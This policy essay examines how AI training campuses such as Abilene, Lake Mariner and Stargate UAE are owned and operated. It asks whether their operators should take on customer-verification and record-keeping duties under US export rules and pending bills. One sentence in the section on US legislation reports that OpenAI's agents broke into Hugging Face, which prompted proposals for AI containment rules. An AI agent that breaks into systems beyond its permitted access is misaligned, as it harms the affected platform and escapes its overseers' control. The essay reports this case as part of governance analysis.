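These arrangements suggest the sites are less specialized than "custom built" implies. Google expects to be able to use TeraWulf's building if Fluidstack fails, and lenders expect someone else to want the racks. The trade publication Capacity writes that the chip lease has "no clear precedent" in the data center leasing market.

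#### A direct lease in Kentucky

Anthropic has begun to rent buildings without Fluidstack. In 2026 it signed 20-year leases with TeraWulf, worth about $19 billion, for 401 megawatts at a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. According to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*, TeraWulf expects to own and operate the campus and to deliver the halls between late 2027 and mid-2028.

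Google guarantees these leases too, but each guarantee starts only when the last hall under that lease is ready. TeraWulf and its lenders bear the risk until then, on a project that will cost $4 billion to $4.5 billion (Moadel's *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (2026)). Each guarantee ends if Anthropic's credit ratings become high enough.

Anthropic may want to go further. In June, Maine Mirror's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a report in The Information that the company planned to lease and operate its own data centers and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over a gigawatt in total. At such a site, the landlord would supply the building and electricity but have no part in running the machines. OpenAI has also leased directly, taking a planned 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy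 (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, during President Trump's visit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

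The first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is the part connected to OpenAI. Under the plan the partners announced in 2025, G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The partners have said little publicly about who will own the chips, how long OpenAI has committed for or how much it will pay.

OpenAI may not have the whole cluster either. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. They might use OpenAI's models running there, which would leave OpenAI as the only direct customer, or they might buy capacity from G42 or Oracle. Even if OpenAI takes the full gigawatt, it would have only a fifth of the planned campus.

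Iran attacked several Gulf states in 2026, damaging two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April its armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to spread most of the campus over several locations and are considering underground halls and air defenses, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources. The first phase is expected to stay where it is, near an air base that hosts US troops. G42 said work was going as planned.

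In late October 2026, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating by the end of the year (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026).

Investment runs in both directions. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers and to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips. Gulf funds have also reportedly discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If they do, investors from the host country will own part of OpenAI, the tenant.

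### The answers side by side

| Question | AWS AI Factory | Abilene | New Carlisle | Lake Mariner | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has exclusive use? | One customer or its chosen community | OpenAI, in eight buildings; Microsoft has the site next door | Anthropic, according to outside analysts | Fluidstack, in most of the campus, probably for Anthropic | Unclear |
| Who has title to the land and buildings? | The customer or its landlord | Developers and investors; division unclear | Amazon, presumably | TeraWulf's project companies | Unclear; G42 leads the project |
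| Who has title to the chips? | AWS, probably | Oracle | Amazon | AI XPV Platform | Unclear |
| Who has custody? | The customer, for the building | Crusoe and Oracle, probably | AWS | TeraWulf and Fluidstack, probably | G42, probably |
| Who operates the machines? | AWS | Oracle, probably | AWS | Fluidstack, at least in part | OpenAI and Oracle, as planned |
| What does an assessor examine? | No boundary published | No boundary published | No boundary published | No boundary published | No boundary published |
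| Whose law applies? | The site's country, plus US law for AWS | United States | United States | United States | UAE, plus US export rules and US law for American companies |
| What are the contract terms? | Negotiated individually | Part of a reported deal of over $300 billion in five years | Not published for the site | Building: ten years, $6.7 billion; chips: five years | Not published |

The assessment row has the least information. Companies announce megawatts, jobs and dollars, Epoch AI's profiles cover construction and chips, and none of these sources defines an authorization boundary. An assessor could probably treat New Carlisle as part of AWS and question one company about the building, hardware and staff. At Lake Mariner, the assessor would have to question TeraWulf about physical access and power, Fluidstack about the technicians, and Anthropic about the software. AI XPV Platform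 owns the racks but may have no staff on site.

The UAE cluster reverses the legal position of a European sovereign cloud, whose local customer worries about a foreign provider's government. In Abu Dhabi, the user and at least one of the operators are American, while the host country has physical control of the site. The CLOUD Act could reach data that OpenAI or Oracle controls there, as it reaches AWS in Germany. The Emirati authorities could presumably enter the buildings or cut off their power.

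### How the campuses differ from the older products

#### Scale

Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 Nvidia chips in each of the Abilene campus's eight buildings. Nvidia's standard racks for these chips hold 72, so each building has roughly 700 processor racks. The largest Oracle Dedicated Region has 450 racks, and most of them presumably draw far less power each than those at Abilene.

The CIA capped the first period of its 2013 cloud contract at $600 million for a complete computing service. Anthropic's Kentucky leases also differ in scale, costing more than thirty times as much without including any computers.

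At this size, providing the building and providing the machines have become separate businesses. TeraWulf's construction costs at Lake Mariner are about $8.9 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates the total cost of the Fluidstack buildings there, including chips, at $14.3 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. On those figures, TeraWulf, which owns the site, accounts for less than a quarter of the investment. In an ordinary cloud, one provider would have paid for both the building and the machines.

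The two parts also have contracts of different lengths. The five-year lease on the racks will end about halfway through Fluidstack's initial ten-year term, and somebody will have to decide what to install next. An Outposts customer does not have this mismatch because the subscription covers both the rack and the service.

#### Control of the software

A Dedicated Region customer picks from Oracle's catalog, and Oracle decides how those services work. Developers of frontier models write most of their own training software and may run one job across an entire building, so they have little use for a catalog of 200 services. They need the provider to supply working chips, fast connections between them and replacement parts.

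Anthropic has the most control at the Fluidstack sites, where it leases the racks. It could choose the software from the lowest level up, leaving Fluidstack with the physical work and some monitoring. Public information doesn't show how much of the control plane Fluidstack runs there. AWS probably keeps more control at New Carlisle, because it designs the chips and normally manages the layer beneath its customers' programs.

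Analysts quoted in Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* think AI companies want more control over supply and costs than the big cloud companies give them. A bank that buys a Dedicated Region also wants control, mainly over where its data goes, but it is usually happy for Oracle to run the machines.

#### Dependence on one tenant

Losing one Outposts customer would make no noticeable difference to AWS's accounts. TeraWulf is more exposed. In the third quarter of 2026, leases to AI companies brought in $63 million of its $76.2 million in revenue, and Fluidstack is about to become by far its largest tenant. The project companies that own individual buildings are even more exposed, since some get all their income from one tenant.

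This gives a smaller operator a strong reason not to interrupt its tenant. If TeraWulf's project company shut off power because it suspected misuse, it might lose the rent that repays its lenders, and a dispute could follow over whether Google had to step in. AWS would lose a lot of revenue if it suspended Anthropic, but it has many other customers and other uses for the chips. Oracle is in between because it has other businesses, but its reported contract with OpenAI is large enough to matter a great deal to it.

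The dependence is mutual, because an AI developer that loses a gigawatt of capacity can't replace it within weeks. The tenant therefore has a strong reason to keep paying.

#### Choice of site

Customers choose where most on-premises clouds go, because they already have the building.

At a campus, the developer usually provides the site. A large grid connection, permits and long-lead equipment take years to obtain, and Epoch AI notes that land with power is not interchangeable with land without it. TeraWulf had an old coal plant with a grid connection. Anthropic and Fluidstack took sites from several such developers so that construction could run in parallel.

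The AI developer therefore often neither owns the machines it uses nor has physical custody of them. In this respect a campus is more like an ordinary cloud region than like an Outposts rack, which the customer keeps in its own locked room. A direct lease such as the one in Kentucky could change this if it lets Anthropic control access to its halls.

A tenant can still influence the location before construction begins, as OpenAI did when it moved its planned Abilene expansion elsewhere. The UAE is the exception, because two governments agreed on the host country as part of a wider deal on chips and investment.

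#### Investment in the tenant

Financial ties between supplier and customer, such as Amazon's stake in Anthropic, are common among the AI campuses. Amazon had no such stake in the CIA, and Oracle does not finance its Dedicated Region customers.

A supplier that owns shares in its tenant may learn things from financial reports or meetings with management that a cloud provider would not. It also has more to lose if it restricts the tenant or reports it to a regulator. Which effect is stronger depends on the rights that come with the shares, which differ between deals and are mostly confidential.

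## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

A developer that trains AI models on someone else's campus depends on the companies that power the site, replace broken parts and sometimes allocate the machines. Since 2023, policy researchers have proposed using such companies as a check on the developer. Their proposals mainly concern cloud providers, so extending the idea to a company with one customer requires a justification, and the older dedicated clouds are an obvious place to look for one.

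### The case for a checkpoint

The basic proposal is customer verification, often called know-your-customer or KYC, which requires a provider to establish who its customers are. Banks must do this to help prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government should extend the requirement to companies that supply processing power for AI.

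The argument started from cost. The computation used to train AI models had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, and most developers rented computing power because they couldn't afford their own data centers. Their providers therefore knew who was using unusual amounts of it. Providers could also measure that use, because they billed by the chip-hour, and anyone who knows the type of chip can convert chip-hours into a number of operations.

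Renting also gives a government more control than selling does, because a provider can cut off remote access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip or dictate its use. In 2023, however, US cloud providers didn't have to verify customers before renting them advanced chips, and Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

Egan and Heim wanted the government to set a threshold of computation that only developers of the most advanced models would cross, and to revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would collect information about customers above the threshold, check it for fraud, keep records and report high-risk cases to the Commerce Department. The department would need new staff to run the scheme, and other countries would need to adopt something similar.

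Five months later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, described four roles that a provider could play:

- securer: protecting the machines and the AI models on them from theft and attack;
- record keeper: noting who used how much computing power;
- verifier: checking customers' identities and some facts about their work;
- enforcer: restricting or refusing service to a customer that breaks the rules.

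Airlines already maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. Heim and colleagues thought compute providers could do the equivalent without reading customers' files, because billing and technical data would probably show whether a job was a large training run and how much computation it used. Those data would not show what data the model was being trained on or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

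In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US infrastructure providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The proposal would not have covered a campus for OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

### US rules and bills in December 2026

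Federal law still appears to impose no general duty on a provider to verify an American AI developer or record what it trains. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. The FRONTIER Act was one of the bills waiting for committee work in August. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) described an attempt to add rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

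The US government has moved faster on foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has not treated cloud services as exports. BIS took this position in several advisory opinions from 2009 onward, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute estimates that renting could increase China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent in 2026.

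The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if they know that it will provide significant computing power "to or for" companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

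Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to rate chips. Chips like those at OpenAI's campus in Abilene have a rating of roughly 40,000 each, so about 300 of them, or four racks, would reach the threshold. Sites that share work as one system count jointly toward it.

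The rule continues to apply after the chips arrive. If a data center later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain a license. Data centers and chip exporters must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could change.

The rule depends on which chips a site has and which companies benefit from them, not on a definition of cloud services. A campus in Malaysia that served one Chinese developer would need a license, as would a site with a thousand customers.

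Congress has been considering a broader power. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access itself. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Senate version covers only "cloud infrastructure services", which it defines using NIST's definition of infrastructure as a service.

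That reference to NIST could let a foreign developer with a whole campus argue that it isn't using cloud computing, because a single customer running a single job pools no resources. The argument might fail, since NIST also recognizes private clouds, but the House wording avoids it. As of July 30, the Senate had not voted, and Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defense bill.

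Other measures use KYC in narrower ways. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some chip exports to China only if the recipient runs rigorous KYC checks to keep out unauthorized remote users. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

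### The argument

Supporters of a checkpoint could use the history of dedicated clouds like this:

1. Exclusive use and a customer's own site did not stop contracts and officials from treating the supplier as a service provider.
2. The supplier's duties followed the layers it operated, such as the building, the hardware or the control plane.
3. AI campuses resemble the older products in both respects.
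4. Campus operators should therefore have provider duties for the layers they run.

The premises describe past practice, but the conclusion is a recommendation, so the argument also depends on the reasons for that practice. A duty that made sense for an Outposts rack makes sense at a campus only if its purpose applies there too.

### Whether exclusive use made a difference

Officials in several unrelated fields have treated one-customer arrangements as services. The CIA bought its cloud as a commercial service. The US tax rules of 2025 classify computing on servers reserved for one customer, in that customer's building, as a service. The EU's NIS2 directive lists private clouds among the clouds it covers. Tax officials and cybersecurity legislators had no common interest in treating these arrangements as services, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a seller's contract or AWS's statement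 that it isn't leasing its racks, since sellers choose the labels that suit them.

There are two awkward exceptions. FedRAMP leaves out some systems that only one federal agency uses, and the EU's Data Act reduces the duties of a provider that builds a service for one customer. A campus operator with a single customer can cite these exceptions to ask for the same treatment.

The FedRAMP exemption exists because no other agency would reuse the assessment. That reason doesn't apply to single-customer AI computing. An agency can be trusted to examine its own system because its own data is at risk, but nobody would rely on an AI developer to check whether it was misusing its own machines.

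The Data Act's exception is even narrower, because it mainly relaxes duties that help customers leave a provider. A campus operator that qualified might have fewer duties to Anthropic or OpenAI at the end of a contract, but the exception would give it no reason to stop keeping records of a training run.

Exclusive use therefore has not generally changed how officials classify a supplier. But the exceptions show that lawmakers drop a duty when it is pointless for a supplier with only one customer. A campus operator could accept that it is a provider and still argue that a particular duty should not apply to it.

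### Whether duties followed operation

The usual division of security work in a cloud supports the claim that they did. When a federal agency moves work from an AWS region to an Outposts rack in its own building, the agency becomes responsible for the locks and power supply, while AWS still runs the control plane.

But the rack is a counterexample. Only AWS may normally open it, yet FedRAMP's certification excludes the hardware. AWS also exempts services on the rack from its availability targets, whereas Oracle does not exempt its Dedicated Regions. These terms depend as much on bargaining and the assessor's convenience as on who operates what.

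A supporter can reply that two companies may divide losses between themselves however they like, because both have agreed. A duty toward the public needs a better basis than private agreement. Operation is a sensible one, since the company that runs a layer has the information and access needed to carry out the duty. TeraWulf, for example, can control who enters its buildings in New York, but it can't count chip-hours with only an electricity meter.

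This reply changes the claim from a description of what the precedents did in every case to a proposed rule that many of them follow. The rule also has a weakness at campuses with a long chain of companies. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf would be responsible for the doors, Fluidstack for the technicians and Anthropic, if it is the user, for nearly all the software. All three could meet their duties while only Anthropic had a record of what it trained.

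This can go wrong even with one provider. In Microsoft's digital escort arrangement, officials accepted the company's security plan without learning that the engineers were in China. With four companies, there are more places where such a fact could be left out.

### Whether campuses are similar enough

Project Rainier in Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and AWS runs the site, looks most like an ordinary cloud. Abilene is fairly similar, with Oracle in AWS's place.

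The main objection is that AI developers write most of their own software and need little from a provider's catalog of services. This objection is weak by itself, because customers of infrastructure as a service, such as a bank renting a virtual machine, have always chosen and run their own software.

The objection is stronger when the tenant also controls the layers underneath. Anthropic may control them at the Fluidstack sites, where it leases the racks, and its landlord in Kentucky is closer to a co-location center than to a cloud provider. A practical test is whether the operator can remotely take a machine away from the tenant. If it can, it has a control plane, and therefore records of which machines the tenant has used. If only the tenant can remove machines remotely, the operator mostly provides the premises and technicians.

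The checkpoint proposals don't fit these sites neatly either. Heim and colleagues focused on companies that "own and operate data centers". It isn't clear that any company at Lake Mariner does both.

A landlord would still have some useful information. Suppose it knows from power use and delivery records that a building like those at Abilene holds 50,000 chips, and that each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a round number for illustration. The building would then perform 5 × 10^19 operations a second and take about 23 days to reach 10^26, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report a model.

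The landlord couldn't tell whether all those operations went into one model, since the tenant might have trained ten smaller ones. But it could use its figures to check the developer's report, though not to replace it. If the developer reported a 10^26-operation run in a building that had been at full power for only a week, either the report or the estimate of the chips would have to be wrong.

The resemblance is strong for AWS and probably Oracle, weaker for Fluidstack, and poor for a landlord, so "campus operator" is too broad a category for a single set of duties.

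### Protection for the customer or from the customer

Most of the precedents protect a customer's data. FedRAMP assessors test whether outsiders can get into an agency's system, and European buyers want sovereign clouds so that foreign governments can't read or interrupt their work. A checkpoint on AI development would instead protect other people from what the customer does. A provider's skill at keeping intruders out of a system doesn't by itself give it a legitimate role in monitoring the customer who rents it.

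This is a more serious problem for the argument than the exemptions, because it concerns the purpose of the duty. Only the securer role largely avoids it, because if thieves copied a dangerous model from a campus, the developer would lose valuable property and the public would be exposed to whatever the thieves did with it. Existing security rules are therefore a suitable starting point, though they might have to be stricter for a site holding advanced models.

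Precedents for record keeping, verification and enforcement must come from elsewhere. Heim and colleagues cite banks, airlines and communications companies. Providers must also report child sexual abuse material. Such duties do not depend on how many customers a company has, so a bank must look for money laundering even if one client supplies most of its deposits.

The November chip rule is a closer precedent because it makes data centers investigate their customers to protect US security. But it concerns foreign companies that the government already regards as a risk, and an American developer can fairly object that it has not been listed as one.

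Some of the older clouds support the opposite conclusion. Customers paid for disconnected clouds partly so that the supplier could not see their work. An AI developer could want the same protection, particularly from a provider that also develops AI models, as Amazon and Google do. Heim and colleagues would limit providers mostly to data they already collect for billing and maintenance. That would answer much of the privacy objection, but it would also limit verification to the type and size of a job. For more detailed checks, they suggest "confidential computing", in which the hardware could let a customer prove facts about a program without revealing it, but they say this needs more research.

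### When the provider already knows the tenant

Identity checks were meant for providers with thousands of customers, any of which might be a front company. AWS doesn't need them to know who Anthropic is, because Amazon has invested billions of dollars in the company. A compute threshold is meant to separate large customers from small ones, so it is of little use at a campus whose only tenant could cross it within weeks.

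The objection defeats the simplest form of KYC, but it doesn't settle who else uses the machines or who is behind the tenant. At Lake Mariner, Humain's Saudi site and Stargate UAE, the provider may know the company that pays its invoices but little about the users beyond that company.

Tenants can also change, for example if Google takes over Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner. An operator that verified its customer in 2026 could be serving a different one on the same machines by 2029. The chip rule deals with a similar problem overseas by applying to a later change of use, even when the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

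A one-time identity check would add almost nothing for a well-known tenant, so a sensible duty would be to report changes such as a new user, a sublease or a foreign owner.

### Bargaining power

Large customers have already negotiated away a provider's right to suspend their service. Under the reported terms of Israel's Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon can't cut off the government's access even if it breaks their rules. An AI developer that rents an entire campus has similar leverage, and a small landlord that needs the rent to repay its lenders has little power to refuse such terms.

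This objection works against voluntary checks but is weaker against a law, because two companies can't agree to waive a legal duty. A law can also protect the weaker company. US law bars banks from telling clients that they have been reported for suspicious activity, which makes it harder for the clients to retaliate. Campus operators could report under a similar rule.

Enforcement is harder than reporting. A report costs the operator little, but cutting power to a gigawatt campus could cost billions of dollars and interrupt a service that millions of people use. The operator might also owe damages if it turned out to be wrong. An operator in TeraWulf's position would probably wait as long as the law allowed. A government that wanted the power cut would do better to order the operator to do it and take responsibility for the decision.

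The tenant also has leverage before construction because it can choose another country for its next campus. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme needs several governments to adopt it. Moving an existing campus is much less realistic, since grid connections and permits take years.

### Duties on the developer or the site

The long chain of companies at some campuses suggests that it would be simpler to regulate the developer. The developer knows what tests it has run, what the model is learning and who can use the finished model. It also remains responsible when it moves from Amazon's chips in Indiana to another company's in New York.

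The US government has already addressed a developer directly. IAPS recounts a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic used its own software to shut off access to the models. IAPS doubts that the authority behind the letter clearly covered remote use.

The case for also involving providers is that a developer's account of its own work may be unreliable. Heim and colleagues worry that companies will have growing incentives to obscure the results. A different company keeps the provider's records on different systems, so a false report would have to match them to go undetected. That benefit is smaller when the provider owns shares in the developer or depends on it for income, but even then the provider has invoices that an inspector could demand.

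Regulating the site itself would avoid arguments about who the provider is. Britain's pending cybersecurity bill takes this approach with its size thresholds for data centers. But someone still has to register the site and answer an inspector's questions. A building's power use also doesn't show whether it is used to train AI models or mine bitcoin.

These approaches can work together. A developer could report a training run, the company running the machines could record how much computing power it supplied, and the building's owner could report who occupies it. The argument from precedent supports only the duty on the company running the machines, along with security rules for each company's own layer. A duty on the developer needs a separate justification, and the harm its models might do is a good one.

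### Three draft definitions

The choice between these approaches shows up as soon as someone has to write a definition. Suppose a legislature wants to impose record-keeping duties and is considering three drafts:

- Public offer: anyone who offers computing services to the public.
- Another person: anyone who operates computers for another legal person.
- Site size: whoever controls a site that uses more than 50 megawatts.

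The size limit comes from a November 2026 bill by Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer. It would make AI data centers above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The figure is not standard. The South Dakota Legislature's memorandum *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) notes that definitions vary and that the International Energy Agency uses 100 megawatts for the largest class.

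| Arrangement | Public offer | Another person | Site size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outposts rack in a bank | AWS is covered | AWS is covered | No; a rack uses a few kilowatts |
| The CIA's 2013 cloud | Unclear; AWS serves the public, but this system doesn't | AWS is covered | Unknown; power use isn't public |
| Disconnected cloud run by a partner | Partner, if it sells to all comers | Partner is covered; Google isn't | No, at a handful of racks |
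| Campus run for an AI lab | AWS is covered if the test looks at the whole company; a firm with one client may not be | Whoever runs the machines is covered; the landlord isn't | Covered |
| Campus the lab owns and runs | Not for its own training | Not covered, unless a subsidiary runs it | Covered |

The public-offer draft is the easiest to avoid. A company could set up a subsidiary that served one AI lab and did not advertise, and the subsidiary would have no duties. A lab that owns its campus and sells access to a chatbot arguably offers a computing service to the public, so the draft could, oddly, require it to keep records on the chatbot's users but not on its own training runs.

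The "another person" draft follows the argument from precedent most closely. It covers AWS and Oracle at their campuses however many customers they have. It is unclear whether "operates" includes replacing broken chips on racks that the tenant leases, which matters for Fluidstack. The word "person" could turn an ordinary company reorganization into a regulated service, because a subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent. The draft also covers a technician who looks after a dentist's server, so it needs a minimum size.

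Fifty megawatts would be a high minimum. At Abilene's ratio of equipment to power, it corresponds to about 24,000 chips, roughly 80 times the 300 that would trigger the November chip rule. An operator could also stay below the minimum by splitting a cluster between two 40-megawatt sites, unless the legislature counted linked sites together, as BIS does.

The site-size draft covers both AI campuses but doesn't specify who should keep the records. If TeraWulf were responsible as the owner of Lake Mariner, it would have to obtain records from two tenants, Fluidstack and Core42, whose machines it may not be able to see. The draft would also cover large bitcoin mines and ordinary cloud regions.

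A legislature could combine the last two drafts by covering anyone who operates computers for another person, including a parent or sister company, above a chip threshold that counts linked sites together. That would include AWS in Indiana and exclude the dentist's technician. It would miss a lab that owns and runs its campus within a single company, because there is no provider. Egan and Heim left open whether their scheme should cover such in-house computing, but Heim and colleagues wrote that a developer shouldn't be able to escape coverage by calling its use internal. Covering in-house computing would mean putting the record-keeping duty on the developer. This may soon matter, since Anthropic has reportedly considered leasing and operating its own data centers.
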